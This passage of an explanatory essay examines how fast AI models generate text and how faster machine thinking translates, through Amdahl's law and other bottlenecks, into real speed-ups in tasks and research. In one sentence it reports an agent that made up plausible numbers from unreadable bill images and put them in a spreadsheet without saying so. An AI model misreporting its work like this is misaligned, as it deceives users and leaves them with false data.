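The simplest way to raise the limit is to store each parameter in fewer bytes. Using half a byte instead of one doubles the limit to 320 tokens per second, though the lower precision can make answers worse.

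Eight chips can each hold an eighth of every layer and read their shares at the same time, which would ideally raise the limit from 160 to 1,280 tokens per second. But the chips have to exchange results within each layer. If a network has 80 layers and each needs two exchanges of 10 microseconds, the exchanges take 1.6 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as reading the parameters, and the speed drops to about 420 tokens per second.

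In practice the loss can be larger. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, reached 163 tokens per second for one user with a version of Qwen 3.5 spread over eight chips. This model uses 17 billion parameters per token. At two bytes per parameter, even eight older A100 chips have enough memory bandwidth for about 366 tokens per second, so bandwidth was not the only limit.

**Specialised chips.** Some chips keep the parameters in memory right next to the processor cores, like the Graphcore chips that simulated a piece of cortex. This memory is very fast but takes up a lot of space. The American company Cerebras makes room for it by building each processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips.

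**Drafting.** A small, fast model can guess the next few tokens, and the large model can then check them all in one pass, because checking a known text is parallel work, like reading a prompt. If the large model accepts each guess with probability p, and the small one guesses k tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − pᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and k = 4, each pass produces about 3.4 tokens on average. If drafting and checking make each pass take 20% longer, the text appears 2.8 times as fast. Predictable text speeds up the most because the small model guesses it correctly more often.

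Diffusion models write a rough version of many tokens at once and improve all of them over a few passes. If a model produces 100 tokens in ten passes, it averages ten tokens per pass instead of one. MPost's *Inception Labs Launches Mercury 2, Diffusion-Based Reasoning Model* reports the company's claim that this method produces more than 1,000 tokens per second on Nvidia chips.

### Many users at once

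Companies usually serve many users at once on the same chips, because a chip can use each parameter it reads for every user's text. The table continues the example of 50 gigabytes of parameters, with an assumed 1 gigabyte of cache for each user's text.

| Users at once | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 ms | 157 | 157 |
| 10 | 7.5 ms | 133 | 1,330 |
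| 50 | 12.5 ms | 80 | 4,000 |
| 200 | 31 ms | 32 | 6,400 |

With 50 users instead of one, the chip produces about 25 times as much text, but each user's text arrives half as fast. In practice, it can slow down more, because different users' tokens often need different parameters. *SPAD* (2025) notes that with enough users, calculation becomes the limit instead of memory.

Fast service is therefore expensive. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers the same model at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for a higher price. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, paid six times the standard price for fast mode on Claude Opus 4.6. It observed about 40 tokens per second in standard mode. Fast mode at first produced more than 100 tokens per second but later dropped to about 70.

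### Speeds in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists measured speeds for more than 250 models. The table shows a selection from early November 2026. The setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and the index score combines results from several ability tests. The total times are consistent with an answer of about 500 tokens, or 375 words.

| Model and setting | Index score | Tokens per second | Wait for first token | Total time | Words per minute, wait included |
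|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), high | 60 | 89 | 152 s | 158 s | 140 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 58 | 91 | 18 s | 23 s | 970 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), max | 59 | 94 | 627 s | 633 s | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 48 | 78 | 23 s | 29 s | 770 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), max | 57 | 67 | 348 s | 356 s | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 52 | 51 | 8 s | 18 s | 1,260 |
| Mercury 2.5 (Inception Labs) | Not given | 1,178 | 3.6 s | 4.1 s | 5,600 |
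| Celeris-1 | Not given | 1,581 | 0.6 s | 0.9 s | 25,000 |

Once they start to answer, the leading models in the table write 51 to 94 tokens per second, or about 14 to 26 times as fast as a person speaks. Mercury 2.5 and Celeris-1 are more than ten times faster than those models, but without index scores it is hard to tell how much ability is lost for that speed. The software developer Willison (2026) compared the regular version of GPT-5.3 Codex with one that OpenAI said could write 1,000 tokens per second. The regular version drew a much better pelican on a bicycle, though one drawing is weak evidence.

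Companies have announced much higher speeds for large models too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* promised up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times the standard speed. Only selected customers could use it at launch. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* notes that OpenAI did not say how many requests reach the maximum speed.

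In June, the Chinese company Xiaomi announced a speed of more than 1,000 tokens per second for a trillion-parameter model on a standard eight-chip server, according to Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026). Dr. Web's *1000 Tokens/s* attributes the speed to several changes, including storing parameters in half a byte each in part of the model and predicting several tokens per pass. The fast version is about ten times as fast as the standard one and costs three times as much. Both the OpenAI and the Xiaomi figures are the companies' own.

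### Why tokens per second overstate the advantage

At their highest settings, models spend most of their time on reasoning that the user doesn't see. If GPT-6 Astra reasoned as fast as it wrote its answer, it would have produced about 23,000 hidden tokens during the 348-second wait, or 47 for every token of the answer. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 5.5 would have produced about 59,000 hidden tokens. With the wait included, both models delivered text more slowly than a person speaks, and Opus was slower than an average typist.

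A language model that stops to think about a hard question is not necessarily thinking more slowly than a person, who would also stop to think, perhaps for hours.

More reasoning often raises scores only a little. Gemini 4 Carbon took nearly seven times as long at the high reasoning setting as at the medium one and scored only two points more. GPT-6 Astra took 20 times as long at its maximum setting and scored five points more. Claude Opus 5.5 had a larger gain, scoring 11 points more but taking about 22 times as long.

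Faster writing doesn't shorten a task by the same factor. Cerebras reported that GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode produces output 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5. But when it gave both models the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Sol finished only 7 times as fast, in 11 hours and 11 minutes compared with 78 hours and 27 minutes, according to tbreak. Their accuracy was similar. Sol may have written more tokens per question, or fixed delays may have taken up a larger share of its time.

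Many tasks also require an AI agent, which is a language model that uses other software as tools. It writes a command, waits while a program runs, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) used time stamps to separate the time agents spent generating text from the time they spent waiting for tools. Waiting for tools took between 54% and 73% of the time, depending on the model. If tools take 60% of the time, generating text 14 times as fast makes the whole run only 1.6 times as fast, and even generating it instantly would make the run only 1.7 times as fast.

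A faster model may also take more steps. In the same experiments, the smallest of three Qwen models wrote faster than the other two but completed about as many steps per minute, because it took more and shorter steps.

Failed attempts add to the time an agent needs to finish a task. *BIABench* (2026) tested six agents on analyzing biological images. Runs that failed almost completely took a median of 21 minutes, while those that scored at least half marks took 10. On the same task, longer runs scored neither better nor worse on average, so the failed runs probably took longer because their tasks were harder. An agent that succeeds half the time and can tell when it has failed makes an average of one failed attempt per success. At the median times, each finished analysis would therefore take 31 minutes instead of 10.

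An agent may not notice how long it is taking. *AgentTime* (2026) points out that a language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from the text it receives. Unless software tells the agent the time or stops it, it may keep working long after the result is no longer worth the wait.

### People and agents on the same tasks

A fair comparison of speed should hold people and agents to the same standard, because agents can produce bad work very quickly. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents had to write new tasks for another AI model at a suitable level of difficulty. The model Kimi K3 scored 0.18 with 45 minutes per task and 0.54 with 180 minutes. It needed the extra time mainly to test its drafts on the other model and adjust them. A comparison based only on finishing time would favour the 45-minute version, though its work was far worse.

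In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues compared 48 hired professionals with four AI agents on 16 computer tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing a company's web page. Three people did each task and could use any software they liked, including AI tools. A program checked the results against set requirements.

On tasks that both a person and an agent completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, though an agent can enter a whole file in one action while a person types it piece by piece. An average task cost $24.79 with a person and $0.94 or $2.39 with an agent, depending on the model.

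But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. When one agent could not read the numbers in pictures of bills, it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. The agents probably completed the tasks that suit them best, so the 8.5-fold advantage may not apply to the rest. Even when they succeeded, their work was sometimes worse than people's. Two of the three people who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent's version fitted only laptops.

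How much time an agent saves depends heavily on how often it fails. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and an agent 7, a person needs 5 minutes to check the agent's work, and the person has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Average time per finished task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42 min | 1.4 |
| 90% | 18 min | 3.3 |
| 100% | 12 min | 5.0 |

Even an agent that always succeeds saves less time than its speed alone would imply, because checking its work takes almost as long as the agent took to do it. An agent could do better than these figures if it corrected its own mistakes, or worse if its errors went undetected.

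People can also divide a task with an agent. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent failed at a data analysis because it could not navigate the files. After a person collected the files, the agent did the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than when a person did it alone. But workers who relied on AI to do entire tasks took 17.7% longer than those who used no AI, partly because they had to check and correct its work. The workers chose how to use AI, so those who relied on it for entire tasks may also have been less skilled to begin with.

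The agents in this comparison used models from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer models succeed at harder tasks but do not always save time. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), professional developers worked on six robotics tasks with or without an AI agent. On the first day, those with the agent were no faster. In one task with a 60-minute limit, both developers without AI finished, after 38 and 42 minutes, while both with the agent ran out of time. Average quality was also lower with the agent (1.8 versus 2.5 for code). With only two developers per task in each group, differences in skill could have influenced the results. The test also measured people working with an agent rather than an agent alone.

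### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure that compares AI agents with people in hours is the time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model spends on it.

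METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It estimates the time for some tasks where it has no reliable measurements. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write it as

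chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour one. The time the model takes does not appear in the formula. A model that ran twice as fast but solved the same tasks would have the same time horizon.

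A longer time horizon doesn't mean that a model works faster or can work alone for longer. METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time. But finding and fixing a series of errors in a complex program does count as a long task, because each fix may reveal the next error.

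Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that range in 2026. Time horizons for tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

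METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, because they write code faster, need fewer attempts and look up less. It gives no exact figure, since the time varies with the model, the company that runs it and the other software involved. The gap would be smaller for an expert already familiar with a project, because the people METR tests know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, agents were 8.5 times as fast as people on tasks that both completed. At that speed, an agent would take about 34 minutes on a job at Opus 4.5's time horizon, but about half of the attempts would fail.

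## How faster thinking changes the work done in a given time

An agent that does its own part of a job 8.5 times as fast as a person rarely speeds up the whole job by that much, because faster thinking does not shorten the wait for cells to grow, tests to run or colleagues to reply.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to any work in which one part gets faster and the rest does not. Let p be the share of elapsed time that goes into thinking, and let thinking become k times as fast. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes p/k for the thinking and 1 − p for everything else, so

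speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

The earlier formula for doubling conduction velocity is the same law with k = 2.

A research project might take 50 working days, 40 of thinking and 10 of experiments. If the researcher thought 100 times as fast, the thinking would take 0.4 days, but the experiments would still take 10. The project would then take 10.4 days, a speed-up of about 4.8 times. If the original 50 days had been half thinking and half experiments, the speed-up would have been just under 2 times.

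| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes up 80% of a project's time (p = 0.8), going from 100 times human speed to a million times raises the project's overall speed-up only from 4.8 to 5. Staying at 100 times and halving the time for experiments would raise it to 9.3. Thinking counts towards p only if it delays the project. If the researcher writes up one result while waiting for the next, writing faster saves no time.

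### Why the share of thinking changes

The formula treats p as fixed, but people reorganise their work when part of it gets much faster. The researcher could do ten times as much thinking, which would take her 4 days at the new speed. If the better planning and simulation let her drop three-quarters of the experiments, the project would take 6.5 days instead of 10.4, a speed-up of 7.7 over her original pace.

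She could also run the experiments in parallel. Suppose there are five, each takes two days, and the design of each depends on the yes-or-no results of all the earlier ones. She could prepare every version in advance: one of the first experiment, two of the second, four of the third and so on, 31 in all. Running them together takes two days. Even if designing them takes six times as much thought as the original plan, she finishes in 4.4 days, more than 11 times as fast as at first. This requires about six times as many experiments and a laboratory big enough to run them all at once.

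Choosing better tasks can also help. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each one-per-cent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. If one idea in ten works and each takes a day to test, a success takes ten days on average. Someone who could pick ideas that work one time in four would need four days, without running any test faster.

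Thought cannot replace every experiment. To learn whether a drug causes harm after five years, someone has to wait five years or find a reliable early sign of harm. Faster thinking can also lengthen waits for testing and approval, because it produces more ideas and drafts for other people to review.

### One fast thinker or many copies

If a problem takes 100 hours of thinking at human speed, 20 of those hours might be serial and the other 80 might be work that can be done in parallel. A hundred copies working at human speed would need 20 hours for the serial part and 0.8 hours for the rest, or 20.8 hours in total. One thinker at 100 times human speed would finish the whole problem in one hour.

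In theory, one fast thinker is never slower than a group of slower copies with the same combined speed, because it can do their separate pieces of work one after another in the same total time. But copies are easier to provide, because a chip produces far more text in total when it serves many users at once.

Copies are well suited to searching. If each attempt at a problem has a chance s of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N copies succeeds is

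1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 50 copies working independently will succeed 92% of the time. The gain is smaller if the copies share blind spots, and someone still has to recognise the right answer. The copies can also work on 50 separate projects, each waiting for its own experiment, so that more projects get done in a given time, though no single project finishes sooner.

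Serial speed matters more for a long proof in which each step depends on the one before, or for an emergency that leaves little time to decide. Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *Superintelligence*. He calls many minds working together a collective superintelligence, and considers it best at problems whose parts can be solved and checked separately.

### A program rewritten in 11 days

Running many copies of an AI model at once can greatly shorten a suitable project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a May 2026 project to move Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically prevents many memory errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite it. He did it in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude running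 at once, about 33 times as fast in elapsed time.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Then he set agents to work on all 1,448. For each piece, one agent wrote the new code, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. Within two minutes, the agents were interfering with one another. One set aside unfinished changes, and another discarded them. Sumner banned the commands that caused this and divided the agents among four separate working copies of the program.

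Writing the first version took only a small part of the 11 days, so doing it instantly would have saved about a day. The project's log records almost 800,000 added lines on the first day of commits, when none of the code worked yet. The agents then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and get Bun's tests to pass on six platforms. They also had to wait for the machine, because one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

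The job suited copies unusually well because agents could translate most files separately and the old program already defined what the new one should do. Bun's existing tests, with more than a million individual checks, showed whether the new program behaved correctly. A team building a new product has to decide what to build and starts without such tests.

The year of human work is Sumner's estimate, since no team of engineers did the same port for comparison. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude that was not yet public. A single success is also not enough to estimate how often such projects fail.

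The speed-up also depends on what counts as finished. The 11 days end when the new version had passed all the tests and Sumner merged it. He later found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began using the new version on 17 June, about 45 days after the start. The software developer Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own installation. The speed-up measured to 17 June is about 8, although a port written by people might also have needed weeks of checking after it passed the tests.

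The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner says the realistic alternative was not doing the port, because it was not worth a year without other improvements. Amdahl's law compares two ways of doing the same work, so it does not count work that becomes worthwhile only because it is fast.

### More code than people can review

Most companies do not have a million ready-made checks, so they rely on people to review code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues normally review before merging it into the program.

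The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The immediate gain was about 12%, and the rest came as people used the tools more.

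Developers chose when and how heavily to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the increase in early 2026 to general trends.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. If each reviewer had kept the same workload, output could have grown only 1.5-fold. Instead, the company relied more on automated review:

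| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Code review still delayed the work. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than similar ones by the same developers. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

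The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of useful work, because a request can contain a valuable feature or a trivial correction. The median request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so smaller requests do not explain the higher count, but no one measured what the added code achieved. Conditions at the company also favoured AI, with no limits on spending and a lot of recent code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

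Other projects show a smaller change in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Reviewing AI code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, although He and colleagues found no difference.

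### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains through to the release of finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

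| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of development combines the previous stage's output with more effort, such as testing and review. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25. An elasticity of 0 would mean code could not replace the effort at all, and one above 1 would mean it could largely replace it.

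If code became unlimited and people put the same effort into the next stage as before, the output of that stage would rise by a factor of at most

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. With θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the factor is only 1.26. Amdahl's law gives a limit of 2 for work that is half writing and half review, because it assumes that people move on to the next piece of work as soon as they have finished writing. If the programmers and reviewers are different people, the programmers' saved time does not give the reviewers more hours.

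New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been worse, or people may not have discovered them yet.

The study has important limitations. People chose when to adopt the tools, although before that their activity had followed the same trend as the comparison group's. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Counting releases also misses improvements within each one, so the 30% figure could understate the gain if a typical release now contains more.

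### The pace of AI research

AI research needs experiments as well as code. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to a company figure cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Yet in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI.

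The two findings are compatible. If programming had taken up less than 57% of research time and had become eight times as fast, with nothing else changed, research as a whole would be less than twice as fast. The actual gain in programming is probably smaller, because more lines of code do not mean proportionally more progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

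The September finding is Anthropic's assessment of itself, and the company has no identical laboratory without AI for comparison. The finding also does not rule out a lasting gain of, say, 50%, or a brief doubling.

Asking staff how much faster they work is not a reliable way to measure the speedup. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

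Tests of agents working alone isolate AI's contribution but cover only a narrow problem. METR gave six models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a version that was already highly optimised. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it can fill baskets quickly at first and then stop being useful. A burst of easy improvements would therefore be a poor guide to the later pace.

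### Forecasts of compressed progress

The boldest forecasts assume that thinking takes up nearly all the time needed to do a task. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a simulated brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These speeds are far beyond those of existing simulations of small pieces of cortex, which have reached about 20 times real time.

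The arithmetic is right for work that consists only of thinking, such as much of mathematics. But a thesis that needs a year of field measurements would still take a year. Bostrom recognises that the physical world would seem very slow to a fast mind, and expects it to prefer working with digital objects and other fast minds.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. Its main premise is that the amount of research AI systems can do will grow far faster than the number of human researchers. That growth depends at least as much on running more copies of AI systems as on making each copy think faster.

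If thinking accounts for 80% of the time that technological progress takes, even infinitely fast thinking would compress a century of progress into 20 years. To compress it into ten, thinking would have to account for 90% of the time, or experiments, construction and approval would also have to become faster. They could, since better planning can replace some experiments and robots could run more of them, but this is a separate assumption.

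Adding researchers also tends to make them get in one another's way and repeat one another's work. For example, if the pace of progress grew with the square root of research labour, making progress ten times faster would take 100 times as much labour. Cheap copies could supply that labour, but a shortage of laboratories or chips could still hold them back.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three scenarios, including one in which people continue to direct the work. The Decoder reports that in this scenario, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each piece of work could then receive at most a hundredth or a thousandth of the human attention it gets now. The company that He and colleagues studied only about doubled its output per developer, yet most of its pull requests already went through without a written comment from a human reviewer. The scenario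 therefore depends on automated checks that people can trust without repeating them.

### Experiments, computing power and institutions

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI research could keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their basic model, better AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power and so produce still better AI. This loop sustains an acceleration only if

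r × e × c > 1

where r is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, e is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point of AI capability, and c is the number of points that better algorithms add for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

They take r to be about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c to be about 6.5. The loop can sustain an acceleration by itself only if the product of r, c and e exceeds 1, so e would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that e has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6, too low to sustain an acceleration.

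This is a rough calculation from uncertain inputs, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. A product below 1 also does not mean that progress is slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and that a self-amplifying process can begin before any acceleration is visible.

Limited computing power could weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into final training runs in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. Researchers who think ten times as fast but have the same chips cannot run ten times as many experiments of the same size. The total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, but electricity and money may limit future growth. Faster thinkers might learn more from each experiment,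 but an attempt to measure how far research labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

AI may also improve only some of the algorithms. If two processes each use half the computing power and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency can at most double. This is Amdahl's law again, with computing power in place of time. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that ends when the unimproved part uses most of the computing power. AI might also get much better at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, without improving as much at the work most of the economy needs.

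Institutions can delay the use of AI even where it works. A company may keep people in a role because a law requires it or because customers and managers are slow to change. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may be poor forecasters, but they make many of the decisions about how quickly to adopt AI.

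These obstacles make a century of progress in a decade less likely than thinking speed alone would suggest, but they do not rule it out. Two of the paper's authors say in a research note (METR, 2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

### Work done and time experienced

A fast mind could also experience far more time than its output suggests. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) use the term "subjective rate of time" for how much time a mind experiences per unit of clock time. If a simulated brain were conscious and ran 1,000 times as fast as the original, one second on the clock would feel like about 17 minutes. In the project with 40 days of thinking and 10 of experiments, such a mind would finish only about five times as fast as a person, but the experiments would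 seem to last 27 years unless someone paused the simulation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that subjective duration is what counts when the length of an experience matters morally, as with pain. Work per hour does not measure this duration, since a conscious mind could spend years waiting without producing anything, and a system with no experiences could do a lot of work.
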